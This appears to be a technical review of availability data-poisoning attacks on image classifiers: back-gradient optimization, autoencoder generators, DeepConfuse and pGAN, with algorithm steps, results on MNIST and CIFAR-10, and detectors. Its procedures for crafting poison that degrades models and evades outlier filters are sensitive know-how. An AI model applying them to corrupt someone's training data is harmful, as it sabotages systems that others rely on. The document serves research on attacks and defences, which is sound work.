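# Availability poisoning of neural networks with generators, Stackelberg games and gradient canceling

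## The attacker's problem and how its success is measured

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. An availability attack, also called an indiscriminate attack, is data poisoning that aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs instead of on a chosen few. The term "availability" comes from computer security. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) sort attacks by the harm they do. An availability violation stops a system from doing its normal work, while an integrity violation lets malicious activity go undetected but otherwise leaves the system running as usual.

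Attackers can poison training data because developers rarely produce all of it themselves and instead scrape the web or accept data from users. PDFRate, an online service that detects malware in PDF files, lets users confirm or reject each verdict, and Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that a malicious user could feed it wrong answers over time. Researchers have known since the early 2010s how to poison simple models such as support vector machines, which separate classes with a single boundary. Deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, have proved much harder to damage this way.

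### Training, and where the poison enters

An image classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters *w*. For each image it outputs a probability for every class. A loss function L turns the quality of those outputs into one number, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. Training means searching for the weights that make the loss on the training set as small as possible:

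$$w_{clean} \in \arg\min_w L(D_{train}, w)$$

For neural networks, the search uses gradient descent. The computer calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step η in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

The attacker adds εN poisoned examples to a clean training set of N examples, where ε is the poison budget, but does not change the training procedure. The victim, who does not know which examples are poisoned, trains on the mixture and ends up with different weights. The worse those weights perform on clean test images that neither side used in training, the more successful the attack. The usual measure is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after poisoned training, in percentage points.

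A targeted attack, by contrast, aims to make the model misclassify one particular test example. A backdoor attack aims to do this for any input that carries a trigger pattern, so *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) measures both the success rate on triggered inputs and the accuracy on clean ones.

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in grayscale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as birds and cats. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in color, or 3,072 numbers. TinyImageNet is larger and harder, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes, plus 10,000 images each for validation and testing.

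### What the attacker knows

Most of the attacks on neural networks assume a well-informed attacker. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, study what they call a training-only attack, in which the attacker has the clean training data and knows the victim's model and training procedure but has no access to the test set. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, give the attacker full knowledge of the target system. They concede that this is unrealistic in most practical cases but defend it as a way to find the worst case.

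An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can compute the poison on a surrogate for the victim's model and hope that the damage carries over. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on spam and ransomware detection. They found that poison made for one linear classifier hurt another linear classifier about as much, and hurt a small neural network less but still noticeably. Poison made on the neural network did much less harm to the linear models.

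The attacks also differ in what the attacker may do to a poisoned example. Some let the attacker choose its label. In clean-label attacks, the attacker modifies only the image and keeps the original label, so that a human checking the data sees nothing obviously wrong. In both cases, pixel values must stay within their normal range for the poisoned example to be a valid input.

### The bilevel problem

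The attacker wants the worst possible trained model, and the trained model is itself the answer to a minimization. Writing D_p for the poison and D_val for clean validation images that the attacker holds in place of the unknown test set, Lu and colleagues state the problem as

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w} L(D_{train}\cup D_p,\, w)$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimization with another optimization inside it. The inner problem is the victim's training run on the mixed data, and the outer problem is the attacker's objective, the loss of the resulting model on clean images. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the same formulation as a test problem for general bilevel methods.

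The natural way to attack it is to follow a gradient again, this time with respect to the pixels of the poison. But the poison does not appear anywhere in the validation loss. It affects that loss only through the trained weights, so the chain rule gives a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L(D_{val}, w_*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_{val}, w_*)}{\partial w_*}\cdot\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial D_p}$$

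The left factor is easy to compute, since it is the same kind of gradient used in ordinary training. The right factor measures how the final parameters of an entire training run would shift if one pixel of one poisoned image changed slightly. If the attacker ignores this factor and differentiates the validation loss directly with respect to the poison, the gradient is zero and the poison never changes.

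A toy case shows what the right factor is. Suppose the "model" is a single number *w*, trained to minimize the sum of squared distances to N data points. Training then returns their average. If one poisoned point x_p is added, the average moves by 1/(N+1) for every unit x_p moves. The derivative is therefore known exactly without any training, but no such formula exists for a neural network.

If a model's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that any flat point is a global minimum), the attacker can replace the requirement "train to the minimum" with the equation "the gradient of the training loss is zero" and differentiate that equation. Attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression did this for years. The method requires solving a linear system in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a model with p parameters, solving it directly takes time proportional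 to p³ and memory proportional to p². A small convolutional network (one that scans an image with local filters) for MNIST can have 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 200 billion entries and takes up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Numerical shortcuts avoid storing the matrix, but they still assume that training has reached a flat point to high precision, and developers usually stop training a deep network well before that.

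A convex loss for the victim usually does not make the attacker's whole problem convex. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes the bilevel problem as strongly NP-hard, which rules out an efficient exact algorithm under standard assumptions. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) can replace the victim's training exactly with its zero-gradient condition, because regularized logistic regression has a single best solution. On eight two-class datasets, attacks found by local search lowered predictive performance in most cases, but it remained difficult to prove that any of them was the best possible attack. Deep networks have no known exact replacement of this kind, so when an attack fails, it is unclear whether the network is robust or the optimizer is weak.

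### Back-gradient optimization

The first attempt to carry the gradient approach through every layer of a deep network came from Muñoz-González and colleagues in 2017. They borrowed back-gradient optimization, a technique for tuning the settings of learning algorithms, which gives up on solving the inner problem. It runs a fixed number T of training steps and differentiates through those steps. The attack builds one poisoned point at a time:

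1. The attacker copies a clean training image, gives it a wrong label and keeps that label fixed from then on.
2. The attacker trains the model on the clean data plus this point for T gradient steps, each of the form $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t)$.
3. At the final weights $w_T$ the attacker computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights, $d_w$, and sets a second quantity, $d_x$, to zero.
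4. The attacker then goes back through the training steps in reverse. At each one, $d_x$ decreases by $\eta\, d_w \nabla_x\nabla_w L$, which records how the poisoned pixels influenced that step, and $d_w$ decreases by $\eta\, d_w \nabla_w^2 L$, which carries the sensitivity one step further back.
5. After the last reversed step, $d_x$ is the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned pixels. The attacker moves the pixels along it, clips them to the allowed range and returns to step 2, until the validation loss stops rising.

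Differentiating through a training run normally means storing the weights from every step. The back-gradient method saves that memory by working backward from the final weights, adding back the gradient step that training subtracted to recover the earlier ones. The published algorithm evaluates this gradient at the later weights, so the retraced path only approximates the original, though closely if the steps are small. The products with second derivatives in step 4 take little more computation than ordinary gradients, because a vector can be multiplied by the Hessian without writing out the whole matrix. The time to differentiate through the run therefore grows only in proportion to T, and T can be modest. For logistic regression on MNIST, 60 steps were enough.

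The attack worked against simple models. With 1,000 MNIST training images and less than 6% poison, it almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression, raising it far more than random label flips did. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the data raised the error to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and as much as 25% for a network with one small hidden layer.

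When Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean images of three of the digits, the convolutional network's error barely rose, while logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. The experiment was only a proof of concept with very few poisoned points, but the two tests differed only in the model. The logistic regression result also shows how much the choice of units matters, since it can be described as a doubling of the error or as a 2.3-point drop in accuracy.

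Unrolling a shortened training run has outlived this particular attack. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks* still estimates its gradients that way in 2026, for regression models.

### Why reported numbers are hard to compare

Lu and colleagues argued in 2022 that existing attacks relied on subtly different assumptions, which made comparing them unfair. Four of these differences can make a weak attack look very effective.

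Some attackers add points to the training set, which leaves all N clean examples for the model to learn from, while others alter existing points and may leave no clean examples. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) changed every MNIST training image, with a limit δ of 0.3 on the change to any pixel, and test accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, much worse than guessing. Accuracy after such an attack depends mainly on the clean images that remain. When Lu and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18, a standard deep network for images, still reached 85.77% accuracy, but it reached only 16.65% when they altered all of them.

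Percentages of poison also have two possible denominators. The budget ε divides the number of poisoned points by the number of clean points, while the share λ divides it by the size of the whole mixed training set. The two are related by

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

The gap between share and budget is negligible for small amounts of poison and large for big ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) describe their attack by its share λ, and a 40% share in their paper corresponds to a budget of 67%. The last column below uses the 42,000 clean MNIST images that remain for training after Lu and colleagues set aside 30% for validation.

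| Budget ε | Share λ | Poisoned images added to 42,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 1,260 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4,200 |
| 100% | 50% | 42,000 |

At a budget of 100%, half of the final training set is therefore still clean. An attacker who only adds points can never reach λ = 1, where they would control the entire training set.

An attack's measured success also depends on how the victim trains on the poison. In the stricter test, a freshly initialized model trains from scratch on clean and poisoned data together until it converges. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, follow this protocol and start every run from the same random seed so that differences between attacks do not come from the initialization. The easier test updates a model that is already trained. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning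 Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, gave the attacker the exact weights of a trained MNIST network and injected one poisoned image per attack, and accuracy fell from 96.82% to as little as 8.84%. In a full retraining, that image would be mixed with tens of thousands of clean ones, and Yang and colleagues expect regular retraining of a larger network to weaken the effect. An attacker who can watch training and respond to it has an even greater advantage. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, let the attacker add new poison at every training step, computed from the current weights, and measure the share of poison per batch.

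The size of the training set also matters, even when the percentage of poisoned data is constant. The back-gradient experiments on MNIST used 1,000 of its 60,000 training images. Lu and colleagues tested that attack and an older one against support vector machines with a 3% budget and varying numbers of clean images of the digits 1 and 7. Both attacks grew weaker as the training set grew. Using a small subset also understates the running time of any method that builds its poisoned points one at a time, because 3% of 1,000 images is 30 points and 3% of 60,000 is 1,800. Lu and colleagues also ran the back-gradient attack on a convolutional network with the full MNIST data, where it took 2,153 hours to lower accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

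## Autoencoders that generate poisoned data

The back-gradient attack was slow largely because it optimized poisoned images one at a time. Two groups tried to speed this up by having a second neural network, the generator, produce the poison. Both based the generator on an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then expands those numbers back into an image. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights instead of the pixels themselves. Lu and colleagues later used an autoencoder as the attacker in their game-based method, and Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues trained a generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN).

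### Estimating the effect of each pixel

The attacker whom Yang and colleagues study knows the exact weights *w* of an already trained network. The attacker takes a clean image, for example a handwritten 5, and gives it a wrong label, such as 6. The victim then updates its network on this one poisoned example $(x_p, y_p)$:

$$w' = w - \alpha\,\nabla_w L(x_p, y_p;\, w)$$

The attacker wants the updated weights *w'* to have the highest possible loss on a group of clean images. Since only one update separates *w'* from *w*, the derivative that the attacker needs is short:

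$$\frac{\partial L_{clean}(w')}{\partial x_p} = -\alpha\,\nabla_w L_{clean}(w')\cdot\frac{\partial^2 L(x_p, y_p;\, w)}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}$$

This is the back-gradient calculation with a single training step. Yang and colleagues considered the second derivative too difficult to calculate for a neural network, although Muñoz-González and colleagues computed products of this kind cheaply in the same year. Their "direct gradient method" estimates the derivative by trial and error instead:

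1. The attacker injects the current poisoned image, lets the network update, and measures the total loss on the clean group.
2. The attacker adds a small amount Δx to one pixel, injects the changed image and measures the loss again. The change in loss divided by Δx estimates the derivative for that pixel.
3. The attacker repeats step 2 for every other pixel.
4. The attacker moves each pixel by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to step 1 until the loss settles.

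An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each round needs 784 trial injections, and each injection needs a pass over the whole clean group. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072. With 1,000 clean images in the group, the method took 57 minutes to make one poisoned CIFAR-10 image.

### Replacing the pixel-by-pixel estimate

The "generative method" needs only one injection per round. The attacker first trains an autoencoder, which for MNIST has layers of 784, 200, 200 and 784 units. In each round the attacker injects the current poisoned image, lets the network update once, and runs the clean group through the updated network to get the total loss and its gradient with respect to the clean images' pixels. The reward is this round's loss minus the previous round's, so it is positive if the latest poison did more damage. The attacker combines the reward with the pixel gradients to update the autoencoder, whose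 output is the next poisoned image.

The method collects the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean images, whereas the formula above requires the derivative with respect to the poisoned image $x_p$. The collected gradient shows how to alter a clean image so that the network misclassifies it while its weights stay fixed. It omits how the poisoned pixels changed the weights, which is what makes the bilevel problem difficult. Only the reward measures whether the poison moved the weights in a harmful direction, and it is a single number for the entire image, although Yang and colleagues describe their method as calculating the second derivative implicitly. The generative method is therefore a heuristic that has to be justified by its results.

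The targets were a two-layer network, which had 96.82% accuracy on MNIST, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, which had 71.20% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest accuracy each method reached and the average time to make one poisoned image.

| Dataset | Clean images in the group | Accuracy, generative | Accuracy, direct | Time, generative | Time, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 16.59% | 8.84% | 3.9 s | 346 s |
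| MNIST | 100 | 17.03% | 9.64% | 3.4 s | 36 s |
| MNIST | 10 | 16.41% | 9.67% | 3.8 s | 4.2 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 20.74% | 20.51% | 14.4 s | 3,448 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20.88% | 20.91% | 11.7 s | 581 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23.40% | 20.81% | 12.6 s | 260 s |

The main result, a 239-fold speedup on CIFAR-10 with a group of 1,000, overstates the generative method's advantage because the direct method barely benefits from so large a group. With only 10 clean images, the direct method reached 20.81% in 260 seconds, so the generative method was about 20 times faster at roughly equal damage. On MNIST the autoencoder had almost no advantage, since the direct method with 10 images took about as long and left accuracy nearly seven points lower. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker MNIST result to the small network and dataset, on which the generative method converged too quickly. An inexact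 gradient could also explain it, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

The method is also too slow for mass production, since each of these times is for a single image. At 14.4 seconds each, generating the 1,500 images that make up 3% of CIFAR-10 would take six hours. The direct method would need 60 days at its slowest setting.

### Why one image did so much damage

The single-image update contains no clean images to counteract the poison. Even the unoptimized starting image reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to about 70%, so more than 25 points of the drop came from a single update on an arbitrary bad example. Such examples have little effect after full retraining. When Lu and colleagues added 3% of mislabeled images to MNIST and trained a three-layer network from scratch, its accuracy fell by 0.05 points.

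This fits the caveat from Yang and colleagues that regular retraining would weaken the attack. Their numbers apply to a system that updates on each new example as it arrives, and do not measure the effect of poisoning a few percent of a training set.

They also propose a detector for such a system. It records the loss of every incoming example and issues a warning when the loss exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, it measures the network's accuracy on validation data. It raises an alarm if the accuracy is abnormal and otherwise resets the warning count. The detector adds little computation because training already computes the loss and the slower accuracy check runs only occasionally. On MNIST, every poisoned example had a clearly higher loss than any normal one.

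That gap is unsurprising for this attack, since a network that already recognizes digits will have a high loss on a 5 labeled 6. The detector needs both such a network and poison that contradicts what the network has learned. An attacker can avoid both conditions by poisoning the data before the first training run and keeping every label correct.

### DeepConfuse

DeepConfuse, published by Feng and colleagues in 2019, works this way. The attack adds faint noise to every training image and leaves the labels alone. One intended use is defensive. An organization might want to release data for peer assessment without letting recipients train a good model on it, and the owner of a surveillance camera might want to make stolen photographs useless for training. Feng and colleagues therefore limit how visible the changes are but not how many images they change. They contrast this with conventional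 poisoning, which changes as few examples as possible.

The generator $g_\xi$, with weights ξ, takes a clean image *x* and returns noise of the same size. Its last layer outputs δ·tanh(·). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than the bound δ. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{(x,y)} L(x, y;\, w_*(\xi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_*(\xi) \in \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)} L(x + g_\xi(x),\, y;\, w)$$

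This is the bilevel problem again, with a simulated victim that trains only on noisy images. The obvious procedure alternates between one update of the classifier and one of the generator, but neither network converged when Feng and colleagues tried it. They separated the two updates, borrowing from reinforcement learning, where a separate copy of a network can keep training stable:

1. The attacker creates a classifier with random weights $w_0$.
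2. The attacker trains it on noisy images for a full run while the generator stays fixed. At every step *i* the attacker records the current weights $w_i$ and the batch of clean images $(x_i, y_i)$.
3. The attacker returns to the start of the recording. At each recorded step, the attacker calculates where one update would take the classifier under the generator's current noise: $w' = w_i - \alpha\,\nabla_w L(x_i + g_\xi(x_i), y_i;\, w_i)$. This is a "pseudo-update", because the recorded weights stay as they are.
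4. The attacker measures the loss of *w'* on clean images and changes the generator to raise it: $\xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta\,\nabla_\xi L(x, y;\, w')$.
5. At the end of the recording, the attacker discards the classifier and returns to step 1. Feng and colleagues ran 500 such trials.

The pseudo-update gives the generator a usable gradient because the clean loss in step 4 depends on the noise only through *w'*, which is computed in step 3. For example, suppose the model is a single number *w* with loss $(w - x - n)^2$ on a data point *x* with noise *n*. One update gives $w' = w - 2\alpha(w - x - n)$, so *w'* rises by 2α for every unit of noise. The clean loss $(w' - x)^2$ then has the derivative $4\alpha(w' - x)$ with respect to the noise. If *w'* is above *x*, gradient ascent increases the noise and pushes the model further from the clean point, until the noise reaches its bound.

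DeepConfuse thus uses the exact derivative of a much shorter problem, whereas the reward in Yang and colleagues' method only approximates the derivative. The back-gradient attack follows the poison's influence through T consecutive steps, while DeepConfuse follows it through one step at a time, at every stage of training from random weights to a finished classifier. The one-step derivative omits the noise's effect on all later steps, which DeepConfuse accounts for only indirectly, by training a fresh classifier on the latest noise in each new trial.

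Recording every $w_i$ takes a lot of memory, about 1.8 gigabytes for 1,000 steps with a network of 450,000 parameters. A second version of the algorithm avoids this by keeping two copies of the generator. The fixed copy makes the noise on which the classifier trains, and the working copy receives its pseudo-update and ascent step immediately, while $w_i$ is still in memory. When the run ends, the working copy replaces the fixed one. With the same batches, this produces exactly the same generator as the recorded version, because in both cases the classifier trains only on noise from the fixed generator.

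### Results when every image carries noise

Feng and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small task from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the classifier tells bulbuls (a family of birds) from jellyfish. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 they obtained these averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Pixel bound δ | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training | Accuracy on test noise alone |
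|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 72.98% |
| Two-class ImageNet | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 93.00% |

Guessing would score 50% on the ImageNet task, so the poisoned classifier was close to useless. Its measured accuracy is imprecise, because the test set had only 100 images and the standard deviation between runs was 11 percentage points. On MNIST the attack needed fairly strong noise. Feng and colleagues raised δ from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, and accuracy dropped suddenly once δ passed 0.15.

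An accuracy as low as 0.25% means that the MNIST classifier had learned to be systematically wrong. The attacker can also choose the errors by training the generator to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one. Feng and colleagues used this variant to make the classifier mistake each digit for the next, and 9 for 0. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer on 79.7% of test images and the right answer on 1.48%.

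The CIFAR-10 classifier was a small network with modest clean accuracy, but DeepConfuse also works on a stronger one. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on DeepConfuse images with almost the same pixel bound, 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 94.56% to 31.10%. They also found a simpler and more damaging method, which alters each training image so that a fixed network trained on clean data misclassifies it, and keeps the original labels. A ResNet-18 trained on those images reached only 6.25% accuracy. This method needs no generator, while Fowl and colleagues put the training time for the DeepConfuse generator at five to seven GPU days for simple datasets.

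### Noise as a shortcut

When Feng and colleagues gave the poisoned MNIST classifier only the noise, without the digit it had been added to, the classifier still predicted that digit 95.15% of the time (last column of the results table). The generator had encoded the class of each image in the noise, and the classifier had learned to rely on the noise instead of the picture. This helps explain the damage, because clean test images don't contain that noise.

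Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, showed how easy these patterns are to learn. They trained a linear model, which can separate classes only with flat boundaries, to predict the class from DeepConfuse noise made for CIFAR-10. It reached 100% training accuracy, compared with 49.9% on the clean images. To test whether such a shortcut is enough by itself, they drew one cluster of random noise per class and added it to the images without any optimization. ResNet-18 accuracy fell from 94.69% to 13.54%, and making the noise took less than three seconds. An attacker who can alter every image therefore does not need to solve the bilevel problem. The shortcut may also be easy to remove. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that simple image compression counters 12 attacks that add small changes to images.

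A pattern that a linear model can learn should mislead many kinds of classifier, and Feng and colleagues found that it did. They generated the MNIST noise using one convolutional network, then trained other classifiers on the poisoned digits, including networks with half or twice as many units, a random forest of 300 decision trees and a support vector machine. All performed poorly on clean test images. The noise for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also transferred to several standard deep networks. When they plotted the weights of a linear support vector machine trained on the poisoned digits, these were concentrated in the corners of the image, where digits rarely appear.

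### Results when some images stay clean

All of these results depend on the attacker altering the entire training set. Feng and colleagues also varied the percentage of altered MNIST images. For every pixel bound up to 0.3, their classifier was "robust" as long as fewer than 60% of the images were altered. One of the paper's conference reviewers thought this made the attack less effective, since 60% is a large share.

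Zhe and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, provide exact numbers for two other datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They gave DeepConfuse a pixel bound of 25/255, about three times the one that Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10:

| Share of training images altered | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 40% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
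| 60% | 91.3% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| 100% | 14.8% | 23.5% |

Almost all of the damage appears as the poisoned share of the training data rises from 80% to 100%, the same pattern that Lu and colleagues found with their own noise. At 80%, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are still clean, and the shortcut does not help the network fit them, so it has to learn from their content. Zhe and Sakuma describe the same obstacle from the attacker's side, as a conflict between the victim, who minimizes the loss on clean images, and the attacker, who tries to maximize the loss on other images from the same source.

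An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that noise of this kind mostly makes the images it covers useless for training. They altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with their own clustered noise, and a ResNet-18 trained on the mixture reached 86.3% accuracy. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 86.5%. This is a success for someone protecting data, because the altered images did not improve the network. An availability attacker, however, needs the poisoned examples to make the model worse than it would be without them.

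Zhe and Sakuma designed an attack with that aim, which steers training toward the weights of a network trained partly on wrong labels. With the same pixel bound of 25/255, it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.0% when they altered 40% of the images, but only to 88.4% when they altered 20%. Lu and colleagues tested a much smaller budget of 3% with error-minimizing noise, a method related to DeepConfuse that chooses noise to minimize the training loss. They added the noisy images to a clean CIFAR-10 training set and trained from scratch. A small convolutional network lost 0.44 points of accuracy, and a ResNet-18 lost 0.19.

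## A generator trained against a discriminator and a classifier

Yang and colleagues' autoencoder gave the attacker no control over how suspicious the poison looked. Attacks that optimize only for damage tend to produce outliers, which a defender can filter out before training. In 2019, Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed pGAN, which trains the generator both to do damage and to avoid detection.

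A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or genuine. As the discriminator improves, only more convincing images pass as genuine, so training pushes the generator's output toward the genuine data. pGAN adds a third network, a classifier that stands in for the victim's model.

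### Three networks and one objective

The attacker first chooses a label for the poison, for example the digit 5. The generator G takes a list *z* of 100 random numbers and outputs the 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image, which the attacker labels 5. The discriminator D looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is a genuine 5. The classifier C trains on genuine images of every class mixed with generated ones, and λ sets the share of generated images in the mixture. The attacker trains all three networks on a single objective:

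$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \alpha\, V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\, W(C,G)$$

The two terms are

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$$W(C,G) = -\Big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[L(G(z))] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x}[L(x)]\Big)$$

Here L is the classifier's loss, and 𝔼 is an average over genuine images *x* or random inputs *z*. The genuine images in V all come from the poisoned class, while those in W come from every class.

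V is the usual GAN objective, which is high when the discriminator assigns a high probability to genuine fives and a low probability to generated fives. W is the negative of the classifier's training loss, so maximizing W over the classifier is ordinary training on poisoned data. The generator is trained to lower both V and W. V falls when the discriminator assigns the poison a higher probability of being genuine, and W falls when the classifier's loss on the poison rises. The discriminator and the classifier do not directly affect each other.

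### The alternating updates

Each round of training on MNIST has three stages:

1. The attacker updates the discriminator four times, each time on a fresh batch of genuine and generated fives, to make it better at separating them.
2. The attacker updates the classifier four times on genuine images of all classes and generated fives, to lower its λ-weighted loss.
3. The attacker holds both of those networks fixed and updates the generator once, to lower $\alpha\log(1-D(G(z))) - (1-\alpha)\,L(G(z))$.

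The uneven pace lets the discriminator and the classifier adapt to the current poison before it changes again. Early in training, the generator's images are so crude that the discriminator rejects nearly all of them. log(1 − D) is then almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any gradient. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore maximize log D instead of minimizing log(1 − D), which is a standard substitution.

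An ordinary GAN is fully trained when its discriminator can do no better than guess. pGAN's discriminator stays above 50% accuracy because harmful poison has to differ somewhat from genuine data, so the attacker can't use that accuracy to decide when to stop training. After training, the generator turns each new list of random numbers into another poisoned image in a single pass. The attacker trains the generator only once, however many poisoned images are needed, whereas Yang and colleagues needed several seconds of optimization for every image.

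### Trading damage for stealth

The weight α sets how much the generator gives up in damage to stay hidden. Consider two candidate images, both labeled 5. One is a convincing 5, to which the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.5 of being genuine and which the classifier reads as a 5 with probability 0.9. The other looks more like a 3, and both probabilities are 0.1. Putting these numbers into the expression from stage 3 gives the following values, where lower is better for the attacker:

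| Candidate image | Value at α = 0.9 | Value at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing 5 | −0.63 | −0.16 |
| Looks more like a 3 | −0.33 | −2.08 |

At α = 0.9 training favors the convincing 5, and at α = 0.1 it strongly favors the other image. At α = 1 the classifier has no influence, so pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN that produces harmless fives. At α = 0 the discriminator has no influence, and only the allowed pixel range limits the poison.

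Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated this with two slightly overlapping clouds of points in the plane, which a logistic regression had to separate. At α = 1, the poison covered the same area as the genuine points of its class. At α = 0.2, it had moved toward the overlap between the classes but mostly still passed for genuine. At α = 0, it lay far from both the overlap and the genuine points of its class. When they added eight poisoned points to 40 genuine ones and trained a new logistic regression without a filter, the α = 0 poison was very effective, and the stealthier versions had little effect. Separating two clouds with a straight boundary is an unusually stable problem, however, and they meant the example only as an illustration.

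### Why the generator trains with more poison than the attacker will inject

If an attacker plans to poison 4% of a training set, setting λ to 0.04 to match would make the attack weak. In W, λ multiplies the loss on the poison, so a small λ shrinks the gradient the generator receives from the classifier. The gradient from the discriminator then dominates, and the generator learns to make convincing images that do little harm.

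In their main experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues set λ to 0.9 times the poisoned class's share of the data, or roughly 0.45 for two classes of equal size. They also varied the multiplier from 0.1 to 1, injecting 20% poison each time. Small multipliers gave weaker attacks, and a multiplier of 1 did slightly worse than 0.9. The gradient explanation is not quite complete, because the published algorithm leaves λ out of the generator's update in stage 3. In that algorithm, λ can affect the generator only through the classifier, which learns less from the poison when λ is small.

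The generator therefore trains against a classifier that is exposed to far more poison than the victim will be. The generator's poison suits a heavily corrupted model, and the training does not test how well the poison works in small amounts.

### What the generator's gradient leaves out

A more basic weakness is that the generator never directly raises the classifier's loss on clean images. The classifier's weights are fixed in stage 3, so the generator cannot affect that loss and can only raise the loss on the poisoned images.

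The resulting gradient omits how training on the poison would change the classifier's weights, as does the pixel gradient in Yang and colleagues' method. pGAN accounts for the victim's training only by retraining the classifier between generator updates.

The classifier's loss on the poison does not reliably indicate how much the poison damages clean accuracy. An image of random static labeled 5 may have a very high loss, but a large network can memorize it and still classify every real digit correctly. If the classifier instead learns to label distorted threes as fives, it will misclassify some real threes, as the attacker wanted, but its loss on the poison will have fallen, and the next generator update will move the poison elsewhere. Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of attacks in which attacker and victim share one loss. When they tried that formulation, two neural networks became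 slightly more accurate than before.

The discriminator probably offsets part of this weakness. It penalizes images that look like static, and an image that resembles a real 5 but still has a high loss is likely to lie near the boundary between 5 and another digit, where a wrong example can do harm. If so, the discriminator makes the poison more damaging as well as harder to detect, at least against networks that can memorize isolated outliers.

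### Tests on two classes

Muñoz-González and colleagues ran their main tests on two-class problems. They took the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST and labeled the poison as 5. They also took sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, and labeled the poison as ankle boots. The victim was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on 500 images per class. The researchers trained five generators for each value of α and tested each generator ten times on different samples of data.

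The poisoned images replaced genuine images of their class, so the two classes stayed the same size. At a 40% share, 400 of the 1,000 training images are poisoned. All of them replace fives, so only 100 of the 500 genuine fives remain. The victim therefore learns what a 5 looks like mostly from poisoned images, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

The test was stricter than most in that a filter screened every image, genuine or poisoned, before training. The defender was assumed to have 500 trusted images per class and used them to build an outlier detector for each class. To score an image, the detector draws 20 trusted images at random and measures the image's distance to the five nearest. The threshold was set so that 95% of genuine images would pass.

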